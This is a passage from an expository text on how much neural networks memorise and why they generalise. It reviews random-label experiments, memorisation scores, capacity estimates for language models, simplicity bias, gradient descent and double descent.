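One stronger assumption is that the answer is a sum of separate contributions, one from each measurement. With 20 measurements of ten levels each, a learner then has to find 200 numbers instead of 10²⁰, and each example helps to estimate 20 of them. Shannon's formula for scoring chess positions relies on a similar assumption, since it adds up points for the pieces. The formula goes wrong during exchanges, when a piece's value depends on which other pieces attack and defend it.

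## How much neural networks can memorise

A learner that does well on new photographs must have a bias that suits them. The networks that recognise photographs have room to store every answer in their training sets, so lack of room cannot explain this bias. Lack of room does explain the bias of the 62-parameter adder, which is too small to store the answers to its training examples and has to produce them with a shorter rule.

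### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much neural networks can memorise. Their *random-label test* replaces the correct labels in a training set with random ones, then trains the same network in the same way. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising.

The experiments used two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, while ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

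| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100 | 9.78 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | True | 100 | 50.51 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20 | 0.11 |

A small version of Inception, a network design for images, has about 1.65 million parameters. It memorised the whole training set when the labels were random, and did no better than chance on new images. Zhang and colleagues kept the same training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the correct labels. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. They started fitting these sooner than photographs with random labels, perhaps because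 random images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do.

The CIFAR-10 labels take about 166,000 bits to list, or a tenth of a bit per parameter, so the test came nowhere near the network's capacity.

### Why limited capacity is not the explanation

Small Inception scores 14 points lower on test images than on training images when trained with true labels, and 90 points lower when trained with random labels. The network, the photographs and the training method are the same in both cases. Any guaranteed limit on the gap that depends only on those three things must therefore be at least 90 points, so it cannot explain why the gap is only 14 with true labels.

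Guarantees based on the VC dimension have this weakness, as do two other standard kinds. *Rademacher complexity* measures how closely the best rule the network can represent matches random yes/no labels on the training inputs, where 1 means a perfect match. The test suggests a value near 1 for these networks, which makes the resulting guarantee empty. *Uniform stability* measures the most that replacing one training example can change the trained rule, and it also ignores the actual labels.

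Another candidate was *regularisation*, a name for additions to training that discourage complicated rules. Common types are *weight decay*, which pulls parameters towards zero, and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With both switched on, Inception V3 still fitted 91 per cent of the random ImageNet labels. And with no regularisation at all, it still got 59.8 per cent of new images right when trained on true labels, compared with 77.8 per cent when it had both, plus altered copies of the training images. Regularisation clearly helps, but these networks generalise without it. (There was one exception to the ease of memorising: a network called AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay on.)

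Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels on *n* different inputs of *d* numbers each. The construction works like this:

1. Use *d* parameters to turn each input into a single number, chosen so that no two inputs get the same one. Sort the inputs by this number.
2. Give the network *n* units, each with a threshold just below one of the sorted inputs. A unit outputs zero below its threshold and rises steadily above it. The first input therefore activates only the first unit, the second input activates the first two, and so on.
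3. Set the *n* output parameters in order. The first makes the answer to the first input correct. The second corrects the answer to the second input without affecting the first, and so on to the end.

For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 parameters. The networks in the test had between 1.2 and 1.7 million, so they were *overparameterised*, meaning they had more parameters than they needed to fit the training data exactly. The hand-built network would also fit the true labels perfectly, but its answers for new images would be little better than guesses, so fitting the training set does not determine whether a network will classify new images well.

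### Simple patterns first

The random-label test shows that networks can memorise a whole training set, but not that they do so when there is a pattern to find. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) looks for differences between training on random labels and training on data with a pattern.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network for a single pass through a set of handwritten digits, and repeated this from 100 random starting points. The network got some digits right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. If it stored each example separately, all the examples should have been about equally hard. When the researchers replaced the images with noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than they would by chance.

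Adding noise examples also lengthened training much more than adding real ones did. One would expect this if the network had to store each noise example separately, while real examples partly repeated what it had already learned.

Arpit and colleagues then gave random labels to between 20 and 80 per cent of the training examples. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. As accuracy fell, the network's rule also became more intricate. They measured this by the share of images for which a change too small for a person to notice would alter the network's answer.

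Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. Dropout slowed the memorising of random labels with little effect on accuracy for real images, which suggests that memorising and learning patterns are at least partly separable. How much a network memorises therefore depends on the data, the network and the training method. They did not claim to explain why networks learn rules that generalise when they could fit the data in other ways.

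### Networks that memorised the same labels

A network that has memorised random labels still predicts a label for every new image. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, examined these predictions by training 20 networks on the same CIFAR-10 images. The networks differed only in their random starting parameters.

The 20 networks largely agreed about new images when they were trained on true labels. When they were trained on one shared set of random labels, they agreed almost perfectly about the training images, but on new images they disagreed more and more as training went on, even as they became more confident. The labels that networks with different starting points chose for a new image were spread evenly over the ten classes.

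This result counts against the idea that a memorising network works like nearest-neighbour prediction with one fixed measure of similarity, because all 20 networks would then have copied the label of the same stored image. It is closer to the tie in Mitchell's argument, since random labels leave every answer for a new image equally open and the network's answer depends on its starting parameters. Many rules also fit the training set when the labels are true, but the 20 networks learned similar ones, so they must share a bias towards some of those rules.

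Attri and Guth also found that larger sets of random labels took fewer passes through the data to memorise. The number of passes needed for 95 per cent training accuracy followed the formula *a* + *b*/*n* for *n* images, with *a* about 35 for random labels and 10 for true ones, and *b* about 75,000 in both cases. The formula gives roughly 59 passes for 3,125 randomly labelled images and 36 for 50,000. They take this as a sign that learning one example helps the network learn unrelated ones, but do not explain how. Multiplying by *n* gives a total of *an* + *b* image presentations, so the network may simply need about 75,000 presentations to get started, however many images there are, and then about 35 more for each randomly labelled image.

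### A memorisation score for each example

With true labels, memorising and generalising happen in the same network, so researchers need a way to tell which training answers it memorised. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed a measure in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*:

memorisation score = P(correct label, example in the training set) − P(correct label, example left out).

Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters, so the same data can produce different networks. Suppose 95 per cent of networks trained with a certain odd photograph of a bobsled label it correctly, but only 20 per cent of those trained without it do. The photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.75. Networks might label an ordinary photograph of a bobsled correctly 99 per cent of the time when trained with it and 98 per cent of the time when trained without it, for a score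 of 0.01, because they can learn to label it from the other photographs.

The average score over a training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, small Inception's average score is therefore about 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with true labels.

A high score means that the model did not learn the example's label from the rest of the training set. The stored label may still help with other examples, so Feldman's sense of "memorise" covers more than storing information that is useful only for that example.

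### Why rare cases may need memorising

Feldman uses this measure to argue that a learner may have to memorise to reach the best possible test accuracy. He assumes that the data consists of many small groups, such as images of one bird species from one angle, and that a learner cannot predict a group's label before seeing an example from that group. He also assumes that the groups have a *long tail*, meaning that rare groups together make up a large share of the data.

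Some groups of photographs will appear exactly once in the training set. If such a group accounts for one photograph in 50,000, memorising the example's label will help with other photographs from the group. If the group is much rarer, memorising the label is nearly useless but does little harm. Nobody can tell from a single example how rare its group is, so the best policy is to memorise every such example. For the same reason, it is best to memorise some mislabelled examples, as long as the given label is still the most likely one.

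Feldman calculates the lowest achievable error rate for a learner trained on 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their group. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 17 per cent of new examples therefore belong to groups that are missing from the training set. With ten equally common classes, a learner guessing on these examples is wrong nine times in ten, so even the best learner has an error rate of about 15 per cent.

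Each example that is the only one from its group adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the learner's expected error if the learner fails to fit it, because that is the average frequency of a group that has appeared once. A learner that guesses on all 8,500 of these examples instead of memorising them gets about 7,650 wrong, which raises its expected error by 7 percentage points, from 15 per cent to about 22.

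The argument assumes that the groups have little in common. If a learner could work out a rare bird's label from other birds, it would not need to memorise that label. The argument also assumes that some groups have a frequency near one in *n*. If none did, failing to memorise examples that are the only ones from their group would add almost no error.

### Testing the long-tail argument

Measuring the score directly would mean retraining a network many times for every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced the computation by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the training set. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not, so the same set of networks gave a score for every example.

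On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random. The memorised images therefore contributed slightly more to accuracy than the average image.

More specifically, the theory predicts that memorising individual training images should help with individual test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and including it in the training set raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 2.9 per cent of the test images, and most of those test images depended on just one training image. In CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs, involving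 8.9 per cent of the test images.

They then removed the helpful training images from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72 to 45 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss, so the memorised images helped with a few particular test images and almost nothing else.

Part of the effect is an artefact of how people collected the photographs. The strongest pairs are nearly always near-duplicates or shots from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. More than 80 per cent of the pairs are weaker, and most of these are different photographs of similar-looking things.

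Feldman and Zhang tested whether a network keeps its exceptions in its last layer, separate from its general knowledge. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer but the last, and retrained only that layer on random subsets. Just 38 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorising had evidently taken place in the earlier layers, which also produce the features the network uses to recognise new images.

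*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites the results as support. According to the survey, it is unclear how far the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to more typical datasets. The experiments show that some memorisation improves test accuracy in ordinary training, but they do not show that every possible learner would have to memorise.

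### A rule with exceptions

English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went", so a speaker needs both the rule and the exceptions. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) reduces this problem to a task simple enough to analyse mathematically.

Each input is a long list of random numbers. A hidden rule multiplies them by fixed weights and adds up the results, and the correct label is "yes" if the sum is positive. Most training labels follow the rule, but a fraction ε are coin tosses, which stand for facts. If ε is 20 per cent, half of the coin tosses agree with the rule by chance, so 10 per cent of the labels contradict it. The training data doesn't mark which labels are coin tosses. The learner is scored separately on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling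 the coin tosses.

If the first score alone counted, the coin tosses would be noise and the learner would do best to ignore them, but a learner that ignores them fails on the second score.

One type of learner in the analysis computes its output as a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to all the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity. It can learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it at the same time. In a space with many dimensions, two random inputs are only weakly similar, but each input is very similar to itself. The learner can therefore correct its output for one stored exception while barely changing its other outputs. The many weak similarities to other inputs together produce the rule's answer.

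There is still a trade-off between learning the rule and remembering the facts. Moderate regularisation often improves the rule but makes the learner forget some of the facts. Farné and colleagues identify special measures of similarity that allow a learner to achieve both the best rule and perfect recall. In a version of the task built from CIFAR-10, learners with a fixed measure still faced the trade-off, while deep networks, which learn their own features, largely avoided it.

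In this model, parameters beyond those required for the rule are useful because they store the facts. They do not make the network more likely to get the rule wrong.

### Measuring memory by compression

The evidence so far concerns memorised labels, but a language model could store whole passages of text, so researchers need to measure how much of each passage it has memorised. Reproducing a passage doesn't prove that the model memorised it, since a model that knows arithmetic can complete a sum it has never seen.

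Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation by compression. A model that gives a text the probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits, so the better it predicts the text, the shorter the code. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

bits memorised = code length with the reference alone − code length with the better of the two models.

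If the reference needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 30, the trained model has memorised 70 bits about that sentence. If the text is a question about 2¹⁰⁰ followed by its 31-digit value, a reference that can do the calculation also needs few bits for the answer, so the trained model's success counts as generalisation. But the result depends on the reference, and with a weaker one that couldn't calculate 2¹⁰⁰, the same answer would count as memorised.

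To measure how much a model can hold, Morris and colleagues avoided the problem of the reference by training on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Nothing learned from one string could help with another. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on increasingly large sets of strings. The total bits memorised rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at the model's *capacity*, the most information about its training data that it can store.

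Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Each parameter took up 16 bits of computer memory, so less than a quarter of that space held memorised data. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

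These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

### Eight billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or one bit for every 520 training tokens.

Text averages about four characters per token, so 15 trillion tokens take up some 60 terabytes. Even if compression reduced this to one bit per character, the generous rate that Shieber used, it would still take up 7.5 terabytes, about 2,000 times the model's capacity. (Morris and colleagues put the training set at 7 terabytes on disk, which is plausible only for text compressed about this well.)

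The model therefore cannot have stored more than about one part in 2,000 of its training text, even if it stored nothing else. This is strong evidence that it does not predict ordinary new text by looking up stored passages. The comparison does not depend on the number of possible texts.

One part in 2,000 is about 7 billion tokens, roughly the length of the English Wikipedia, so a model has more than enough capacity to recall particular books word for word. The calculation also assumes that the measured rate holds for a model at least 400 times larger than any in the random-string experiment, but even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

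The image network Small Inception had ample capacity to memorise the labels of all 50,000 training photographs, so the evidence that it generalised comes from its score on new photographs rather than from a capacity calculation.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, which has general patterns to learn, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With larger training sets, they memorised less about each passage and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to save space by sharing information between passages, and they link the change to grokking, a late rise in test accuracy. Once the training set was large enough, the models could complete training passages no more often than unseen ones. In that experiment, which had no duplicate passages, even word-for-word completions of training text came from generalising.

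### Why estimates of capacity differ

An earlier estimate was lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts they learned. Each person had a random date and city of birth, university, subject and employer, plus a city of work determined by the employer. These details amount to about 47 bits. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so one person's details took up about 23 parameters.

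The two studies counted different things. The random strings contained nothing to learn except their exact sequence. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of the biographies and counted only the underlying facts, in a form that a model could use to answer questions such as when a person was born. Learning that two sentences state the same fact presumably takes some parameters too, but these add nothing to the total.

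Capacity also depends on how often each item is repeated in training. With 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000, it fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The random-string models trained on about two billion strings, counting repeats, so they saw each string in a set of a million about 2,000 times.

Useless text can also reduce how many useful facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much text that held no lasting facts. At 100 exposures, the models stored a twentieth as many useful facts as they did without the added text. When every useful passage began with a special marker, the models stored half as many as without the added text, because they learned which passages were worth storing. Rounding a trained model's parameters to 8 bits did not reduce its capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

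Measured capacity varies with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the compression method on random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. The figure may be low because the network must also learn to tell the inputs apart, while the method counts only the information stored about the labels. Even at that rate, small Inception would have room for nearly eight times the labels in CIFAR-10.

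*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a finished model, and found that they memorised up to 2 bits per parameter. It also showed that such measurements can easily come out too low. On one model, the adapter learned general features of the random strings but did not bring any single string below 704 bits in the time allowed, so its measured memorisation was zero.

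The studies agree better on how capacity grows. In all of these measurements that varied model size, capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) also proves that, for texts of limited length, the number of parameters a transformer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of arbitrary items it has to memorise. For some sets of items, letting the transformer write out intermediate steps does not greatly reduce the number of parameters it needs.

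Rules differ from facts because a better method can fit the same skill into fewer parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. If about 500 years are plausible, storing the answer takes about 9 bits, and a model can't work it out by reasoning. Across 93 models with published parameters, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, the share of correct answers rose steadily with each doubling in size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. By contrast, Li cites evidence that a model with 7 billion parameters now matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on tests of reasoning. Larger models also tend to train on more text, which may partly explain why they know more obscure facts.

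## Why networks that could memorise tend to learn simpler rules

The Small Inception network could have memorised the labels of its training photographs, but it learned a rule that also worked on most new photographs. Researchers have looked for the source of this bias in the network's design, the way parameters translate into rules, and the training procedure. They still disagree about how much each contributes.

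### Sharing weights across an image

Designers build in some of the bias towards simpler rules. For example, a layer might read a 28-by-28 image and produce one number for each of the 784 positions, such as the strength of an edge there. If every output has its own weight for every pixel, the layer needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. A *convolutional* layer instead computes each output from the three-by-three patch around its position and uses the same nine weights everywhere.

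Each training image then provides 784 patches for learning those nine weights. An edge detector learned from the top left of an image works in the bottom right without further training, whereas the first design would have to learn a separate set of weights to detect edges there. Patches also repeat far more often than images, because a black-and-white image of this size can take 10²³⁶ forms, but a three-by-three patch can take only 2⁹ = 512.

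A network that treats the rotations and mirror images of a Go board as one position learns about up to eight positions from each example, though this still leaves far too many to store in a table. Reusing weights across the board probably helps more, because the same local pattern of stones occurs in an enormous number of positions.

Sharing weights doesn't prevent memorising, since small Inception is convolutional and fitted random labels. It isn't essential for generalising either. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) compared a convolutional network with a plain one on CIFAR-10 photographs, with the ten classes merged into two. After training on 10,000 images, the convolutional network got 32.0 per cent of new images wrong and the plain one 34.1 per cent. Guessing would get 50 per cent wrong,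 so most of the improvement over guessing did not depend on convolution.

### Random parameters and simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues propose that the bias comes from how parameters determine a network's *function*, meaning the answers it gives to all possible inputs. Many different parameter settings give the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complex ones.

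A single unit can show the effect. Suppose it has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero and "no" otherwise. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* can each be 1 or −1, there are eight settings. With four of them, the unit's answer is the same for every input, although only two of the 16 possible functions are constant.

The main experiment used a network with seven yes/no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can represent almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew its parameters at random up to ten billion times, without training, and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, with the *r*-th most common function appearing about once in 89*r* draws. If all functions had been equally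 likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice.

To measure simplicity, they wrote each function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and applied a *Lempel-Ziv* measure, which is related to the method behind zip files. It counts the pieces a program needs to build the string if the program can copy any sequence that has already occurred. The string 010101… needs only three pieces (a 0, a 1 and one long copy), while a random string needs many. All the functions that appeared often were simple by this measure, and other measures, such as the length of the shortest equivalent logical formula, gave similar results.

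A bias toward simple rules helps only if the true rule is also simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on complex functions, it generalised badly, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

These results left open whether the bias towards simplicity was what made networks generalise, because researchers had no good way to vary it. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias in networks with a certain type of unit by starting them from larger random weights. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. As in Mitchell's argument, a learner that picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half does no better than chance on the test half. When the true function was simple, the strongly biased networks did well and the weakly biased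 ones did much worse. Both did badly when the true function was very complex.

Even the weakly biased networks strongly favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This was not enough to offset the number of complex functions, which grows exponentially with complexity. There are about 2ᴷ functions with a complexity of *K* bits. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9*K*), the total is about 1,000 times higher for functions with 100 more bits of complexity. In the strongly biased networks, the two effects nearly cancelled.

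Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, where networks that started with larger weights generalised worse. They could not calculate the probabilities of individual functions for networks of that size, so this evidence is less direct.

### Updates that examples share

Training may also introduce a bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, describes a widespread belief that the standard training procedure, *gradient descent*, is biased towards solutions that generalise. For each training example, gradient descent calculates a *gradient*, a list of how quickly the error would change if each parameter changed. It then averages the gradients and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. *Stochastic* gradient descent (SGD) uses only a few randomly chosen examples at each step.

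Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, attribute the bias towards simpler rules to the averaging of gradients across examples. Gradients add up when many examples would change a parameter in the same way, but a change that comes from only one example becomes small when averaged. They call this the theory of *coherent gradients* and illustrate it with a learner that multiplies each of six inputs by a weight and adds the results.

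| Example | Six inputs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Training 2 | 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1 | −1 |
| Training 3 | 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, −1 | −1 |
| Training 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Test | 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 | −1 |

The learner could memorise the training examples by setting each of the first four weights to 1 and the others to 0. Its answer to the test example would then be 0. Or it could set only the sixth weight to 1, which also fits the training examples and gets the test example right.

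Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero. All four training examples push the sixth weight upwards, while each of the first four weights is pushed by only one example, so the sixth grows four times as fast. Training ends with the sixth weight at 0.8 and each of the first four at 0.2, so the test answer is −0.8. With 99 training examples of the same kind, it would be −0.99.

If the sixth input is always zero, no two examples have anything in common, and gradient descent sets the first four weights to 1, which is pure memorisation. The same procedure thus memorises one dataset and generalises from the other.

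Chatterjee and Zielinski also consider replacing the average with the median. In the toy example, the four gradients push the first weight with strengths 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the median is zero and that weight never moves. Only the sixth weight changes, and it reaches 1.

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes Saxe and Sodhani's related result that when a network can solve a problem in several ways, it tends to use the one it learns fastest. Solutions that apply to many examples are faster to learn because they get more frequent and more consistent updates.

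Gradient descent can't produce this bias on its own, though. A lookup table has a separate parameter for each state, so gradient descent would fill in only the entries for the training states. Examples can reinforce each other only if they have something in common and the network has parameters that respond to it.

Training can even find common structure when the labels are random. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) repeated the random-label test with *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of each photograph, such as crops and mirror images. Every copy kept its original's random label, and the network still learned the labels of all the original photographs.

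Anagnostidis and colleagues tested what else the network had learned from the randomly labelled photographs and their altered copies. They took the numbers it computed before its last few layers and used them for nearest-neighbour prediction with the true labels. This classified 76.2 per cent of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 40.6 per cent for an untrained network and 12.4 per cent for one trained on random labels without the altered copies. They suggest that there were too many copies to memorise separately, so the network had to learn what different versions of a photograph have in common, and that those features also help to recognise new photographs.

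### Guessing until a network fits

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested whether gradient descent is the source of the bias by finding networks without it. Their method, *guess and check*, draws all the parameters at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise tries again. On small training sets, these networks did about as well on test images as networks trained by SGD. If gradient descent were the source of the bias, they should have generalised badly.

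*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports a similar finding for more practical methods. When researchers trained one network with 13 different procedures, its accuracy varied, but it always generalised far better than a linear model.

Guess and check works only for very small tasks, because a random function has a one in 65,536 chance of fitting 16 yes/no labels and about a one in 10³⁰ chance of fitting 100. Results from such small training sets may not carry over to networks that learn from millions of examples.

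Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large random weights, which make a network's outputs extreme. The training loss is therefore tiny as soon as every training answer is right. The gradients then almost vanish, and training effectively stops before it can improve the network further.

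Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check to tell a handwritten 0 from a 7, using 16 training images. With large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while the scale of the weights made no difference to guess and check. Picking networks at random by guess and check therefore reduced the error from the 50 per cent expected by chance to about 17 per cent, and SGD with standard starting weights reduced it to about 4 per cent. On this task, the architecture accounts for much of the generalisation, but SGD removes most of the remaining errors.

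Peleg and Hein also varied the networks' width and depth. Making the networks wider improved SGD's results but hardly affected guess and check, so Peleg and Hein credit this benefit to SGD. Making them deeper hurt both methods about equally, which suggests that the architecture caused the harm. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is always harmful.

Mingard and colleagues still maintain that, to a first approximation, SGD finds each function as often as random sampling would. They think simplicity bias largely explains why large networks generalise at all, while biases from SGD may matter a great deal for making them generalise better. Peleg and Hein's results are compatible with this distinction, though an improvement from 83 to 96 per cent is too large to call a refinement.

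Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, provide a theoretical reason why random networks can generalise. Suppose a small network with *d* layers of *w* units would give nearly the right answer to every input. Choose a larger network, with *D* layers of *W* units, at random from all those that fit *n* training examples. With high probability, its error rate is at most about

*wdWD* / *n*,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The reason is that one small network corresponds to a huge number of large ones that compute nearly the same function. These take up far more of the parameter space than networks that fit the training data but generalise badly.

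Suppose the small network has 3 layers of 10 units and the large one has 10 layers of 1,000. The large network has about 9 million parameters, but *wdWD* is only 300,000. The number of examples needed therefore depends partly on the size of the smallest network that explains the data. The bound still gets worse as the large network grows, so it doesn't explain why wider networks often do better in practice.

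Madhow and Wang also allow for some wrong training labels, which the chosen network must fit along with the rest. In one version, the error is at most about the network's width *W* times the share of wrong labels, so the guarantee is useful for a network 1,000 units wide only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

### Why extra parameters can help

As a model gains parameters, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak around the point where the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again. This pattern is called *double descent*. The second fall conflicts with a traditional rule of thumb, which is to use far fewer parameters than training examples so that a model cannot fit the noise in the data.

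A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the correct answer is always 1, but noise makes the labels of the two training examples 1.1 and 0.9. Every input has a main feature equal to 1 and some minor features, which are random numbers between −0.02 and 0.02 unrelated to the answer. The learner predicts a weighted sum of the features. If several sets of weights fit the labels exactly, it uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent finds when all weights start at zero.

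| Features used | Parameters | Largest training error | Prediction for a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Main feature | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Main and 1 minor | 2 | 0 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| Main and 100 minor | 101 | 0 | about 0.99 |
| Main and 10,000 minor | 10,001 | 0 | about 0.6 |

With only the main feature, the learner averages out the noise. In the third row, the minor feature is 0.02 in the first example and 0.01 in the second. To fit both labels, the learner must put a weight of 20 on this useless feature and reduce the main weight to 0.7, which makes its predictions for new inputs unreliable. With 100 minor features, the learner can instead fit the difference between the labels with weights of around 0.1 on each, and the effects of these weights mostly cancel out on a new input.

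The learner with 101 parameters has memorised the noise, since it still answers 1.1 and 0.9 on the training examples, but this barely affects its other answers. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*. According to *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, the memorised examples distort the model's answers only for inputs very close to them.

But adding parameters does not always help. With 10,000 minor features, the learner also relies on them for part of the main pattern. It loses that part on new inputs, where the minor features have different values. Overfitting is benign here only if the main feature is strong compared with all the minor ones together.

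Mingard and colleagues note that double descent also occurs in flexible methods other than neural networks, including some that predict from similarities to stored examples.

In 2025, the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that neither double descent nor benign overfitting requires a new theory of learning. A model can be flexible enough to fit almost anything and still have a soft preference for simple rules. One of his examples is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on each term that increases with its power. The model uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. Older generalisation guarantees based on the length of a rule's description already cover this case, because they depend on the rule the learner chooses and not on how many others it could have chosen.

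The 101-parameter learner in the table has such a preference. It could represent the erratic rule with a weight of 20, but it favours small weights and so learns a better rule. Wilson's argument shows that the older theory allows large networks to generalise, but it is harder to find a theory that predicts when they will. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* points out that some recent guarantees based on compression still favour models with fewer parameters, although larger ones generalise better in practice.

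### Building a rule from small tables

A lookup table of whole images has no entry for a new image, but a network of small lookup tables can still produce an output for it. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) built networks in which every unit is a lookup table with only a few inputs. On several tasks made from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, their accuracy on new images was well above chance and closer to that of standard methods than to guessing.

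Combining small tables takes far fewer entries than using one large table. Suppose each table reads eight yes/no inputs, so it has 2⁸ = 256 entries. Eight such tables can read 64 pixels, and a ninth can combine their outputs. The nine tables have 2,304 entries, whereas a single table for 64 pixels would need 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. With 50,000 training images, each entry in the first layer gets about 200 examples on average, though some patterns are much more common than others. A new image is therefore likely to lead to entries that were already filled during training.

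Such a network is biased because it can represent only a tiny fraction of the functions that the single large table could. The tables for adding numbers in blocks of digits save space in much the same way, but in that case the learner already had the rule for combining the blocks.

Chatterjee's networks resemble ordinary neural networks in other ways too. They do better with more layers, and they can memorise random data, though with more difficulty than real data. They are therefore, like nearest-neighbour prediction, a counterexample to premise 4 of the argument from size, that a learner which only stores cases does no better than chance on new ones.

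### When the simplest rule is wrong

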